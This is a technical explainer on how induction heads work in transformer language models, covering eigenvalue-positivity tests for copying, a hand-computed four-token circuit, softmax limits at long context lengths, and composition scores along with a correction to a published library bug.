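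The previous-token head's input is also normalised. In models that keep positions out of the residual stream, this normalisation depends only on the token, so one can apply it to every embedding in advance. But the second layer's divisor depends on everything the first layer wrote at that position, so a fixed table over the vocabulary can't include it.

### How well 64 dimensions can match

Each entry of M is the dot product of two 64-dimensional vectors, the query W_Q W_E a for the current token and the key W_K W_OV W_E b for the recorded token. M therefore has rank at most 64. The identity matrix for 50,000 tokens has rank 50,000, so M cannot be a multiple of it, and some off-diagonal entries must be nonzero.

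Even a rank-two matrix can have a perfect diagonal share. Suppose 50,000 tokens are evenly spaced around a circle, and each has the same unit vector as its query and key. Every row then has its largest entry on the diagonal, but the margin over the next largest is about eight billionths, far too small to make a useful difference after the softmax. Extra dimensions allow a wider margin.

For a rough estimate, suppose each token has a random 64-dimensional unit vector that serves as both its query and its key. A true match has a dot product of 1. Dot products between different tokens are about 1/8 in size, as with the first head's records. The largest of 2,048 such dot products is typically a little over 0.4 and seldom exceeds 0.5. Theoretical work often assumes that dot products between different tokens are zero, as *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) does for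 its embeddings.

Attention also depends on the scale s by which the weights multiply every dot product. The next table shows the matching source's share of attention when there are 2,047 non-matching sources. The random case uses the average of exp(s × overlap) over random directions.

| Scale s | All overlaps zero | Random overlaps in 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
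| 12 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

At a scale of 10, a wrong source with an overlap of 0.42 scores 4.2 and receives about 1/330 of the weight of the true match. The true match loses weight mostly to the many other sources combined, and a slightly larger scale makes up for this. The 64-dimensional limit therefore has only a modest effect at this context length, provided the vectors are as spread out as random ones.

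Unlike random vectors, trained vectors are often similar for similar tokens. If " cat" and " Cat" have a cosine of 0.9, the near-duplicate scores 9 when the true match scores 10, and receives 37 per cent as much weight. A wrong key can also score as high as the correct one if it has a cosine of only 0.5 but is twice the usual length. A low diagonal share in a trained model would therefore be more likely to come from similar tokens, unequal lengths or poorly aligned queries and keys than from a shortage of dimensions.

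### When nothing matches

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even if the current token has not occurred before. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads then default to the start token, whose small value vector adds little to the residual stream. Li and colleagues observed the same default in GPT-2 small on a sequence of random tokens that repeats once. Head 5.1 attended mostly to the start token during the first copy, and during the second it attended mostly to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy.

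M cannot fully account for this default. The previous-token head records the start token at position 0, where it has nothing else to attend to, and at position 1, where the start token is the previous token. The K-composition term therefore gives both positions the same raw score, so another term must favour position 0. The direct term can do this, because the start token's own embedding is present only at position 0.

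The start token's score works as a threshold for matches. Suppose 2,047 other sources all score zero. For the start token to receive 0.9 of the attention when nothing matches, it needs a score of about 9.8. A match would then need a score of about 12.1 to receive 0.9 itself, because it has to outweigh both the start token and the other sources. A weak match that scores 8 would have only about one sixth of the start token's weight, and the head would write almost nothing.

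## The second head's output: copying, and the eigenvalue test for it

Once the induction head attends to B, W_OV determines how the head changes the logits. The head has to raise the logit of B, or of any other token that appears in B's place.

### From attention to logits

In a two-layer model the induction head is in the last layer, so its output goes straight to the unembedding. At the later A, in position i, it adds this to the logits:

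    W_U Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The vector x_j at B contains B's embedding. The sum therefore includes the attention weight on B times B's column in the OV circuit:

    C = W_U W_OV W_E

Column b of C lists how much full attention to token b adds to each logit, and the diagonal entry C(b, b) is the amount it adds to b's own logit. If C(B, B) is 6 and the head puts 0.9 of its attention on B, that attention adds 5.4 to B's logit. A head with a positive diagonal raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. If A had several different successors, the head raises each successor's logit according to the attention that successor receives.

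A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. For a small contribution, B's log-probability changes in proportion to C(B, B) minus the average of column B weighted by the model's current probabilities. The diagonal entry therefore has to exceed that average as well as be positive.

To copy, W_OV has to turn the direction that represents B as an input into one that raises B as an output. These directions can differ because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the unembedding, despite its name, need not be the inverse of the embedding. If W_OV passed B's embedding on unchanged, C would equal W_U W_E, the direct path, which tends to hold bigram statistics. Attending to "Barack" would then raise "Obama" rather than "Barack".

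### Why the key and the value read different tokens

The vector at B contains B's embedding and the record of the preceding A. The key has to use the record, and the value has to use the embedding. The table shows what would happen at the later A under each combination.

| Key reads | Value reads | Head attends to | Head promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| predecessor | own token | B | B |
| predecessor | predecessor | B | A |
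| own token | own token | earlier A | A |
| own token | predecessor | earlier A | token before the earlier A |

Only the combination in the top row continues the sequence. The bottom row is the deduction head that Brinkmann and colleagues found in their path-finding model.

W_K and W_V are separate matrices, so one head can read the record with W_K and the embedding with W_V. If W_V also reads some of the record, the head adds the term W_U W_OV W_OV' W_E t_(j−1), where W_OV' belongs to the previous-token head. This is V-composition, and the term it adds depends on A rather than B. The matrix C does not include this term.

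### Eigenvectors made of tokens

C is too large to read in full, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether a head copies. They considered eigenvectors because copying maps a vector to itself. An eigenvector v of C is a list of weights, one per token, that satisfies Cv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. If λ is a positive real number, attending to a mixture of tokens with these weights raises the logits of the same mixture.

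An eigenvector might cover a narrow group of tokens, such as the capitalized and lowercase spellings of one word, or a broad one, such as all plural words. Most have both positive and negative weights. One with positive weights on singular nouns and negative weights on plural nouns would describe a tendency for each kind of noun to promote its own kind and suppress the other.

Eigenvalues can also be complex, which happens when a matrix turns some tokens into others. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes successor heads, which respond to "Monday" or "one" by raising the logit of the next element in the series. A toy matrix in which each day of the week raises the next day's logit by 1 has seven eigenvalues, which are evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane and sum to zero.

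Eigenvalue positivity summarises all of this:

    eigenvalue positivity = Σ_k λ_k / Σ_k |λ_k|

Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the score is always real. It lies between −1 and 1 and reaches 1 only if every non-zero eigenvalue is real and positive. The weekday matrix has a score of 0, which is correct because it doesn't copy.

Scores near −1 indicate a head that suppresses what it attends to. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports such heads in a model that predicts sequences of vectors. Their QK circuits resembled the identity matrix and their OV circuits resembled its negative, so the heads attended to similar vectors and subtracted them. Copy-suppression heads in language models, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, are the equivalent for tokens.

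The same measure applies to the matching matrix M, which scores the current token against the token recorded at a source position. A positive eigenvalue of M means that some mixture of current tokens attends more to the same mixture of recorded tokens.

### What chance would give

For a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues balance on average. This holds for an untrained head because any W_O is as likely as its negative, and changing the sign of W_O changes the sign of every eigenvalue of C. Elhage and colleagues compare the untrained case to Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers. Ginibre eigenvalues are spread symmetrically about zero, and many of them are complex. The eigenvalues of the OV circuits in their randomly initialised models appeared to follow the same distribution.

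For a 64 × 64 Ginibre matrix, eigenvalue positivity varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so even a score of 0.2 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Reducing the problem to 64 × 64

Finding the eigenvalues of a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix directly would be very slow. But C is a product of two thin matrices:

    C = A B          where A = W_U W_O (50,000 × 64) and B = W_V W_E (64 × 50,000)

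The product in the opposite order, BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O, is only 64 × 64 and has the same non-zero eigenvalues as AB. If ABv = λv for non-zero λ and v, then multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv). The vector Bv can't be zero, because then λv = ABv would be zero too, so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA. The same argument works in reverse.

The other 49,936 or more eigenvalues of C are zero and don't affect the score. The computation needed to find eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of a matrix's size, so the swap reduces it by a factor of several hundred million. The 768 × 768 product W_E W_U is the same for every head, so one can compute it once and reuse it.

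The small version of the matching matrix is W_K W_OV W_E W_E^T W_Q^T, where W_K and W_Q come from the induction head and W_OV comes from the previous-token head.

Swapping the order of a matrix product from AB to BA preserves its nonzero eigenvalues but can change its norm. If A is the column (1, 0) and B is the row (0, 1), then BA is zero but AB has an entry of 1. Both have only zero eigenvalues, but their norms differ. The software library used for the 2021 paper mistakenly computed norms from the swapped product, which distorted the paper's diagram of how strongly heads compose.

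*ReDeEP* (2024) scores copying heads in order to detect hallucinations in models that answer from retrieved documents. It avoids calculating eigenvalues because of the computation required, and uses the trace instead, which is the sum of the diagonal entries and equals the sum of the eigenvalues. It argues that a positive trace suggests more positive than negative eigenvalues. But a matrix with one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of −1 has a positive trace, even though most of its eigenvalues are negative. *ReDeEP* calibrates the estimate with Gershgorin's theorem, by which every eigenvalue lies in a disc centred on some diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For a row of 50,000 entries, this bound is very loose. If the diagonal entry is 5 and the others average 0.1 in size, the radius is about 5,000. The swap makes the exact calculation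 fast enough that neither approximation is needed.

### The 2021 results

Elhage and colleagues first applied the measure to the OV circuits of a one-layer model with 12 heads. Ten scored as significantly copying, and reading the largest entries of the expanded matrices gave the same impression. Attending to a token raised that token's logit most, and the logits of similar tokens somewhat less. The QK circuits restricted this copying to places where the token was a plausible continuation.

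"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" plots each head in the two-layer model as a point, with the eigenvalue positivity of its QK side on one axis and that of its OV circuit on the other. For the induction heads, the QK side is the matching matrix, which is the K-composition term with the previous-token head. All the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both scores are high, as the proposed mechanism requires.

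The OV half of the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying was already common in a model without induction heads. If 10 of the 12 second-layer heads also copied, three heads picked at random would all copy about 55 per cent of the time. High positivity in the matching matrix is much more distinctive, because a one-layer model has no such matrix.

This half is also more open to a charge of circularity, which Elhage and colleagues raise themselves. They selected these heads for having stronger K-composition than chance, then tested them partly by examining the K-composition term. They reply that a large term need not be positive, and that the selection did not favour positive OV circuits either.

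The composition score does not depend on the sign of the eigenvalues. Reversing the sign of the previous-token head's W_O would leave the score unchanged, because a matrix and its negative have the same norm, but it would change an eigenvalue positivity of 1 to −1. A bug in the library used for "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" complicates this a little. Because of the bug, the computed score actually measured how much of the induction head's query was built from the subspace that the previous-token head writes to, so selecting heads by this score already favoured those suited to matching. But this quantity was also a norm, so it could not have favoured positive eigenvalues over negative ones.

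### A perfect score without copying

High eigenvalue positivity does not guarantee that each token raises its own logit. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens with this OV circuit:

    C = | −1  −3 |
        |  2   4 |

The eigenvalues sum to the trace, 3, and multiply to the determinant, 2, so they are 1 and 2, and eigenvalue positivity is exactly 1. But attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 2. Attending to the second token lowers the first token's logit by 3 and raises its own by 4, so the head promotes the second token whichever one it attends to.

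This is possible because the eigenvectors are not at right angles. They are (3, −2) for the eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) for the eigenvalue 2, only about 11 degrees apart. The first token, (1, 0), equals (3, −2) minus twice (1, −1). The matrix keeps (3, −2) the same and doubles (1, −1), so the result is (3, −2) minus four times (1, −1), or (−1, 2). The matrix maps each eigenvector to a positive multiple of itself, but the first token is a difference between the two, and doubling the subtracted part makes the first entry negative.

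Larger matrices allow worse cases. The eigenvalues fix only the sum of the diagonal entries. Unless a matrix is a multiple of the identity, any diagonal with that sum occurs in some matrix with the same eigenvalues. In principle, a head could have only positive non-zero eigenvalues while all but one of 50,000 tokens lowered their own logits. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe such matrices as copying "on average". They still regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, because such eigenvalues are unlikely by default and matched what the researchers saw when they read the weights.

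The two-token matrix has positive eigenvalues but is neither symmetric nor positive definite. *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) wrongly infers from the positive eigenvalues that the OV matrix must be both, which would mean that every mixture of tokens promotes itself on balance.

Attention heads almost never have that property. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, studies the symmetric part of a head's query-key matrix, the average of the matrix and its transpose. He proves that, except for special choices of weights, it has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues, one of each sign per head dimension. This held for all 9,512 heads he inspected, from fourteen language models. The proof requires only that the matrix be a product with a small inner dimension, so it also applies to the OV circuit and the matching matrix. For a 64-dimensional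 head, the symmetric part of C will therefore normally have 64 negative eigenvalues, even if every non-zero eigenvalue of C itself is positive. Some mixture of tokens then lowers its own logits on balance, although no single token has to.

### Other tests of copying

Copying can also be tested directly on the diagonal, either by taking the mean of its entries or by counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's (top-1 self-copying). Elhage and colleagues considered both and found that they also pointed towards copying in their models. A few toy matrices show where the measures disagree.

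| Toy OV circuit | Eigenvalue positivity | Diagonal mean | Top-1 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-token matrix above | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Three tokens; any source raises the first by 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Three tokens; each source lowers itself by 1 and the others by 2 | −0.43 | −1 | 100% |
| Two pairs of near-duplicates; each source raises itself by 3 and its twin by 3.1 | 0.97 | 3 | 0% |

The head in the second row promotes the same token whatever it attends to. Its matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, which is positive, so eigenvalue positivity is 1. With 50,000 tokens, eigenvalue positivity would still be 1, but the top-1 share would fall to 0.002 per cent. Dividing by the absolute eigenvalues removes all information about how strong an effect is or how many tokens share it.

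In the third row, the head always makes the attended token more probable, because every other logit falls further. Neither the eigenvalues nor the diagonal mean reflects this, because both depend on the absolute level of the logits, which does not affect the softmax. Subtracting each column's mean from C before computing either measure fixes the problem. The corrected matrix has a diagonal mean of 0.67 and an eigenvalue positivity of 1.

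The diagonal mean is the trace divided by the vocabulary size. It always has the same sign as eigenvalue positivity, so the two are not independent evidence. Unlike eigenvalue positivity, it reflects the size of the effect, but a few tokens with very large entries can hide many that don't copy.

Top-1 self-copying treats each token separately and would expose both the two-token matrix and the head that always promotes one token. But like the diagonal share of M, it ignores the size of the lead and penalises near-duplicates. In the last row, near-duplicates reduce it to zero, whereas a top-2 count would give that head 100 per cent. The top-1 count also understates heads that work together, as in an open two-layer model whose two induction heads share the copying.

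Counting exact token matches is a poor test for heads that copy something broader. In models slightly larger than the ones they analysed, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and verb forms. When such a head attends to "she", it might raise the logit for "her" more than the logit for "she". The eigenvalue test can detect this kind of copying because an eigenvector can span a group of words.

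*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computes a copy score for the source and target tokens of a particular example instead of summarising the whole vocabulary. The score is a single entry of the OV circuit, on the diagonal when the source and target are the same token. It applies directly to that example's prediction, but it does not show whether the head raised a competing token even more.

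## The whole circuit worked through with numbers

A circuit with four tokens is small enough to compute by hand. The example below uses constructed weights, not weights from a trained model.

The vocabulary is a start token S and the tokens A, B and C. The residual stream has eight dimensions. The first four represent the current token, with one dimension each for S, A, B and C, and the last four record the previous token in the same order. Each token's record has a dimension to itself, which would be impossible for 50,000 tokens in a 64-dimensional head. The example leaves out biases and layer normalisation.

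### The weights

With I for the 4 × 4 identity matrix, the weights are:

    W_E = | I |        W_U = | I  0 |
          | 0 |

    Previous-token head:    W_OV = | 0  0 |
                                   | I  0 |

    Induction head:         W_QK = | 0  6I |        W_OV = | 5I  0 |
                                   | 0   0 |               | 0   0 |

The previous-token head copies the first four dimensions of its source into the last four dimensions of its destination. The induction head compares the current token at its destination with the previous token recorded at the source, and a match scores 6. It then copies the source's current token with a strength of 5. Multiplying out the weight matrices gives a matching matrix of 6I and an OV circuit of 5I. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* found the same three-part structure in a trained model with one head per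 layer.

The previous-token head also needs a W_QK that depends on position. As in the 2021 models, position vectors enter only the queries and keys. Eight positions sit at 45-degree intervals around a circle, in the fifth and sixth dimensions, which are still empty before the first layer. W_QK rotates the circle by 45 degrees and multiplies by 50:

    score_ij = 50 cos(45° × (i − j − 1))

For sequences of up to eight tokens, the previous token receives all but about a millionth of the attention. Longer sequences would need more frequencies. The induction head gets no position vectors in this example.

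Edelman, Edelman and colleagues use a very similar construction in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) to prove that two attention layers with one head each can do this task. They give the residual stream a third block of dimensions for the induction head's output. With only two blocks, the output shares its dimensions with the current token's embedding, so the direct path W_U W_E adds 1 to that token's logit.

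### Running S A B C A

The table shows what each position holds after the first layer, and how the induction head scores it from the final A.

| Position | Current token | Recorded token | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S | 0 | 0.002 |
| 1 | A | S | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 0.990 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.002 |

Position 0 records S because it can attend only to itself. At position 2, the residual stream is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), with B in the first half and A in the second. The induction head's key there is (0, 6, 0, 0) and its query at the final A is (0, 1, 0, 0), so their dot product is 6. The dot product is zero at every other position. The softmax gives B a weight of e^6/(e^6 + 4) = 403.4/407.4, or 0.990.

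Multiplying the attention on each token by 5 and adding the direct path gives these logits at the final A:

    S: 0.01    A: 1.02    B: 4.95    C: 0.01

After the softmax, B has a probability of 0.967. Without the induction head, the logits would be 0, 1, 0 and 0, and B would have a probability of 0.175. With the head present, doubling the copying strength to 10 would raise B's probability to 0.9998 without changing the attention pattern.

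This head makes the prediction worse when nothing matches. At position 2, where B occurs for the first time, all three available sources score zero and each receives a third of the attention. The head raises the logits of S, A and B by 1.67 but leaves C, the correct next token, at zero, so the probability of C falls from 0.175 to 0.038. A trained induction head avoids much of this problem by attending mostly to the start token, whose value vector is small.

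### A leaky first head

Suppose the previous-token head puts only 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. Position 0 still records S alone, but every later position records a mixture of the previous and current tokens.

| Position | Current token | Record | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S | 0 | 0.008 |
| 1 | A | 0.8 S + 0.2 A | 1.2 | 0.026 |
| 2 | B | 0.8 A + 0.2 B | 4.8 | 0.934 |
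| 3 | C | 0.8 B + 0.2 C | 0 | 0.008 |
| 4 | A | 0.8 C + 0.2 A | 1.2 | 0.026 |

The attention on B falls to 0.934 for two reasons. The match at B is weaker, which alone would reduce the attention to 0.968, and both copies of A partly match the query because each position holds a record of its own token.

The logits become 0.04 for S, 1.26 for A, 4.67 for B and 0.04 for C, and B's probability falls only from 0.967 to 0.950. A larger match score can compensate for the leak. Raising it from 6 to 7.5 brings B's score back to 6, but it also raises the score of each A to 1.5, so B's attention reaches only 0.974. Restoring B's attention to 0.990 takes a match score of about 9.1.

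Leaks also seem to matter little in trained two-layer models. In a Redwood Research replication published by Olsson and colleagues, exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference from ablating the previous-token head.

### Two different successors

In the sequence S A B A C A, A is followed once by B and once by C. With exact previous-token attention, B and C both have A recorded as their previous token and score 6, while the other four positions score 0. B and C each receive 403.4/810.9, or 0.498, of the attention.

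The halved attention adds only about 2.49 to the logits of B and C. Each ends up with a probability of 0.432, which leaves 0.136 for the wrong tokens, A and S, even though the context supports only B and C. In the earlier example, the wrong tokens had a total probability of 0.033.

The output probabilities aren't proportional to the counts either. In S A B A B A C A, B follows A twice and C follows it once. The two Bs together receive 0.664 of the attention and C receives 0.332, so their logits are 3.32 and 1.66, which makes B 5.3 times as likely as C. In the construction by Edelman and colleagues, the output itself approaches the frequencies with which tokens followed A. Here the frequencies become logits, and the final softmax exaggerates the difference. A copying strength of about 2.1 would give the correct two-to-one ratio in this sequence, but would reduce the probability of B in S A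 B C A to 0.62.

Trained heads often break such ties. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times. In layer 15, one induction head attended most to the latest repetition, another to the earliest, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it.

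They then mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, so that the same token had different successors in different versions. Most of the heads attended more to successors from the matching version. One did so only after the first three repetitions, which Saanum and Schulz take as a sign of an adaptive learning mechanism. But a head that matches several preceding tokens would also attend more to successors from the matching version, and attention patterns alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

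*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) also compares the attention on each source with the head's average at the same distance. Pooled over all heads, sources that follow a two-token match draw more than twice the attention of those that follow a single-token match, and those that follow a three-token match draw even more. In the hand-built circuit, adding just 0.69 to one successor's score would double its attention relative to the other's. At a copying strength of 5, that would make it about 5.3 times as likely as the other.

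### Longer contexts

The match score of 6 works well in S A B C A because it has only four competitors. Now give the circuit a larger vocabulary, with one dimension per token in each block, and a context of n positions. If one source matches with score s and all others score zero, the match receives

    p = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

and reaching a given share p takes a score of

    s = ln(n − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

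| Context length | Attention on the match at score 6 | Score needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.990 | 3.6 |
| 128 | 0.761 | 7.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.165 | 9.8 |
| 32,768 | 0.012 | 12.6 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0004 | 16.1 |

Each time the context doubles, the required score rises by about 0.69. At 2,048 positions, a score of 6 and a copying strength of 5 raise B's logit by 0.82. This makes B 2.3 times as likely as a token that never appeared, whereas it was 141 times as likely in the five-token sequence.

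*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth when the other sources' scores are random instead of all zero, with an added constant that depends on their distribution. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, for example, the required lead over their average rises by 0.5.

Published constructions usually avoid this problem by letting the scores go to infinity. Edelman and colleagues do this in both layers, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) does it in its two-layer construction for Markov chains of any order. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not how large they must be for a particular context.

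A trained head has a finite range of scores. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if scores stay within fixed bounds, every attention weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head of two Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average gap was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, close to the match score of 6 used here. At that length, a head with a gap of 5.69 can put at most 0.07 of its attention on any one token, and it would need a gap of about 10.5 to put 0.9 there. But the largest gaps were 14.78 and 32.74 respectively, so some heads could focus sharply. The averages cover all heads, and induction heads may well have larger gaps than most.

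The context length matters because of the softmax, not because of how the two heads compose. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro et al., 2025) replaces the softmax with entmax, which can give low-scoring sources exactly zero weight. In sparsemax, one version of entmax, a single match that scores at least 1 higher than every other source receives all the attention at any context length.

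*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) keeps the exponentials but multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with ln n. The match then scores k ln n for some constant k, so its share of the attention is n^k/(n^k + n − 1). As the context grows, this share approaches 1 if k is greater than 1 and 0 if k is less than 1.

However, the logarithm is the right correction only if all the competitors trail the match by the same amount. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) count how many sources, including the best one, score within each distance t of the highest score. They divide the logarithm of that count by t. The largest result over all t is the critical scale, the multiplier around which attention changes from diffuse to concentrated. With 2,047 competitors all scoring 6 below the match, the critical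 scale is (ln 2,048)/6, or 1.27.

A few close competitors can matter more than thousands of distant ones. Suppose ten of the competitors are near-duplicates that score 5. Then 11 sources are within a distance of 1, and the critical scale rises to ln 11, or 2.40. A multiplier of 1.64 would have given the match 0.9 of the attention without the near-duplicates, but now gives it only 0.33.

Hayase and Karakida's experiments also suggest that the multiplier should not grow as ln n in every model. Qwen-7B-Chat, run beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens, predicted best when the multiplier grew roughly as (ln n)² to (ln n)^2.5. When they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model with a separate learnable multiplier for each context length, the learned values grew more like the square root of ln n.

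### Deleting the previous-token record

If we set the previous-token head's W_OV to zero in the S A B C A example, the last four dimensions of the residual stream are zero at every position. This makes every key zero, and therefore every score. The induction head then attends equally to all five positions, with weight 0.2 on each. A occupies two of them, and the logits become 1 for S, 3 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C. The probability of B falls to 0.096, below the 0.175 it would have without the induction head.

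Erasing only the record at position 2 has exactly the same effect, because no other record matches the query. Erasing the other four records instead leaves the attention on B at 0.990.

Without the records, new weights in the induction head could not restore the correct predictions. In S A B C A and S A C B A, the correct predictions are B and C, respectively. Without the records, the final A can attend to the same five vectors in both sequences, only in a different order. A head with no position information computes the same weighted sum for both, whatever its W_QK and W_OV, so it makes the same prediction. With position vectors, the head could attend two tokens back and get both sequences right, but that rule fails on S B A C A, where the token that followed the first A is only one position back.

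## Composition scores: measuring which heads feed which

In the hand-built circuit, only one head could feed the induction head. A trained two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has 144 pairs of a first-layer and a second-layer head, and each pair can compose through queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues narrowed down these 432 possibilities with a score computed from the weights alone.

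### The three formulas

With a prime marking the first-layer head's matrix, the scores are:

    Q-composition:   ‖W_QK^T W_OV'‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV'‖)
    K-composition:   ‖W_QK W_OV'‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV'‖)
    V-composition:   ‖W_OV W_OV'‖ / (‖W_OV‖ ‖W_OV'‖)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the attention score x_i^T W_QK x_j, the source vector x_j is to the right of W_QK, so W_QK W_OV' describes the first head's output entering the keys. The transpose in the Q formula moves that output to the query side.

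The product W_QK W_OV' is the matching matrix M without the embeddings around it. Suppose the destination vector x and the vector y that the first head copies from have independent random entries with mean zero and variance one. The K-composition term x^T W_QK W_OV' y then has a root-mean-square size of exactly ‖W_QK W_OV'‖. The K score therefore measures how strongly the second head's attention scores respond to what the first head writes into the keys, averaged over all directions. Dividing by the two norms removes the effect of the weights' overall size and keeps the score between 0 and 1.

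In the hand-built circuit, W_QK has a norm of 12, W_OV' has a norm of 2, and their product has a norm of 12. The K score is 12/24, or 0.5, while the Q and V scores are zero.

### How large is a large score?

A score of 0.5 would be extraordinary in the 2021 models. To see why, we can split each matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece reads one direction, writes another, and has a strength called its singular value. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, expresses the squared score in terms of these pieces:

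    C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

For K-composition, p_k is the share of W_QK's squared norm that belongs to the k-th direction it reads on the key side. q_l is the share of the squared norm of W_OV' that belongs to the l-th direction it writes, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. Since the p's and the q's each sum to one, C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines of these angles.

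The squared cosines between a unit vector and d perpendicular axes add up to one, so a randomly oriented direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with any fixed direction. For randomly oriented matrices, the square of the composition score C therefore also averages 1/d, whatever their singular values. In a residual stream of 768 dimensions, the score expected by chance is about 1/√768, or 0.036.

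Suppose both matrices have rank 64 and flat spectra, meaning that each matrix's non-zero singular values are all equal. If the first head writes to exactly the subspace that the second uses to form its keys, then C² is 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64, and the score is 1/8. The table compares this with other cases.

| Key-side directions of W_QK and output directions of W_OV' | K score |
|---|---|
| Random orientation, any spectra | about 0.036 |
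| Flat spectra, 1 of 64 directions shared, the rest perpendicular | 0.016 |
| Flat spectra, 5 shared, the rest perpendicular | 0.035 |
| Flat spectra, 16 shared, the rest perpendicular | 0.063 |
| Flat spectra, all 64 shared | 0.125 |
| One shared direction with half of each squared norm, the rest perpendicular | 0.5 |

Two heads can have a clear five-dimensional channel between them and still score no higher than chance. Heads that share only one direction can score four times as high as heads that overlap completely, if enough of each head's weight lies on that direction.

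### Subtracting a random baseline

Unrelated heads almost never score zero, because two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap a little. The chance level also depends on the model's width. It is 0.088 in a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 0.016 in one of 4,096, so a raw score of 0.05 is below chance in the first and about three times chance in the second. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. A positive result means the heads' subspaces are more closely aligned than random ones, and a negative result means they are closer to perpendicular.

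The spread of random scores around the baseline average depends on the matrices' spectra. For two rank-64 matrices with flat spectra, the standard deviation is only about 0.0004, so a score of 0.04 would be about ten standard deviations above chance. If each matrix had one dominant direction, random pairs would exceed 0.04 more than a quarter of the time. Wang accounts for this by subtracting 1/d from each pair's squared score, then dividing by that pair's standard deviation under random rotation.

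### The 2021 diagram and its correction

Elhage and colleagues drew the composition scores of one two-layer model as a diagram of connections between first-layer and second-layer heads. It showed a single first-layer head feeding several second-layer heads through their keys. There was no significant Q- or V-composition, and most heads took part in no composition. The researchers described those heads as roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams. They speculated that a few induction heads were more useful to the model than the skip-trigram heads they replaced, but that no other use of composition was useful enough to replace more of them.

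Chris Olah later published a correction. The bug mentioned earlier was in a library that the team had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. The library applied the swap from AB to BA, which is valid for eigenvalues, to the Frobenius norm as well. Olah suggests that whoever wrote the code may have carried the rule for eigenvalues over to singular values, which determine the norm. For K-composition, the intended and computed quantities were:

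    Intended:   ‖W_Q^T W_K W_O' W_V'‖
    Computed:   ‖W_K W_O' W_V' W_Q^T‖   or   ‖W_V' W_Q^T W_K W_O'‖

Olah describes the result as a measure of how much the induction head's query is built from the subspace that the previous-token head moved data into. In the swapped products, W_K W_O' compares what the first head writes with what the second head's keys read, as intended. But W_V' W_Q^T also compares what the first head reads with what the second head's queries read, which does not belong in a general measure of K-composition. The computed score is high when the first head moves into the keys the same kind of information that the second head uses to form its query.

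An induction head needs exactly this, so the bug made the induction circuit stand out and filtered out other composition. If W_E W_E^T were the identity matrix, the first swapped product would equal the small version of the matching matrix given earlier.

The two measures diverge if the previous-token head in the hand-built circuit reads the last four dimensions of its source instead of the first four. The correct K score stays at 0.5 because the head still writes to the same place, but the swapped product is zero because the queries read only the first four dimensions.

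A valid shortcut does exist. The squared norm is a trace, and within a trace the factors can be rotated:

    ‖W_Q^T W_K W_O' W_V'‖² = tr(W_Q W_Q^T P W_V' W_V'^T P^T)     where P = W_K W_O'

Every matrix in this trace, including W_Q W_Q^T and P, is only 64 × 64. Wang used the same property of the trace to compute the scores for every pair of components in GPT-2 small, including its MLP neurons, in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

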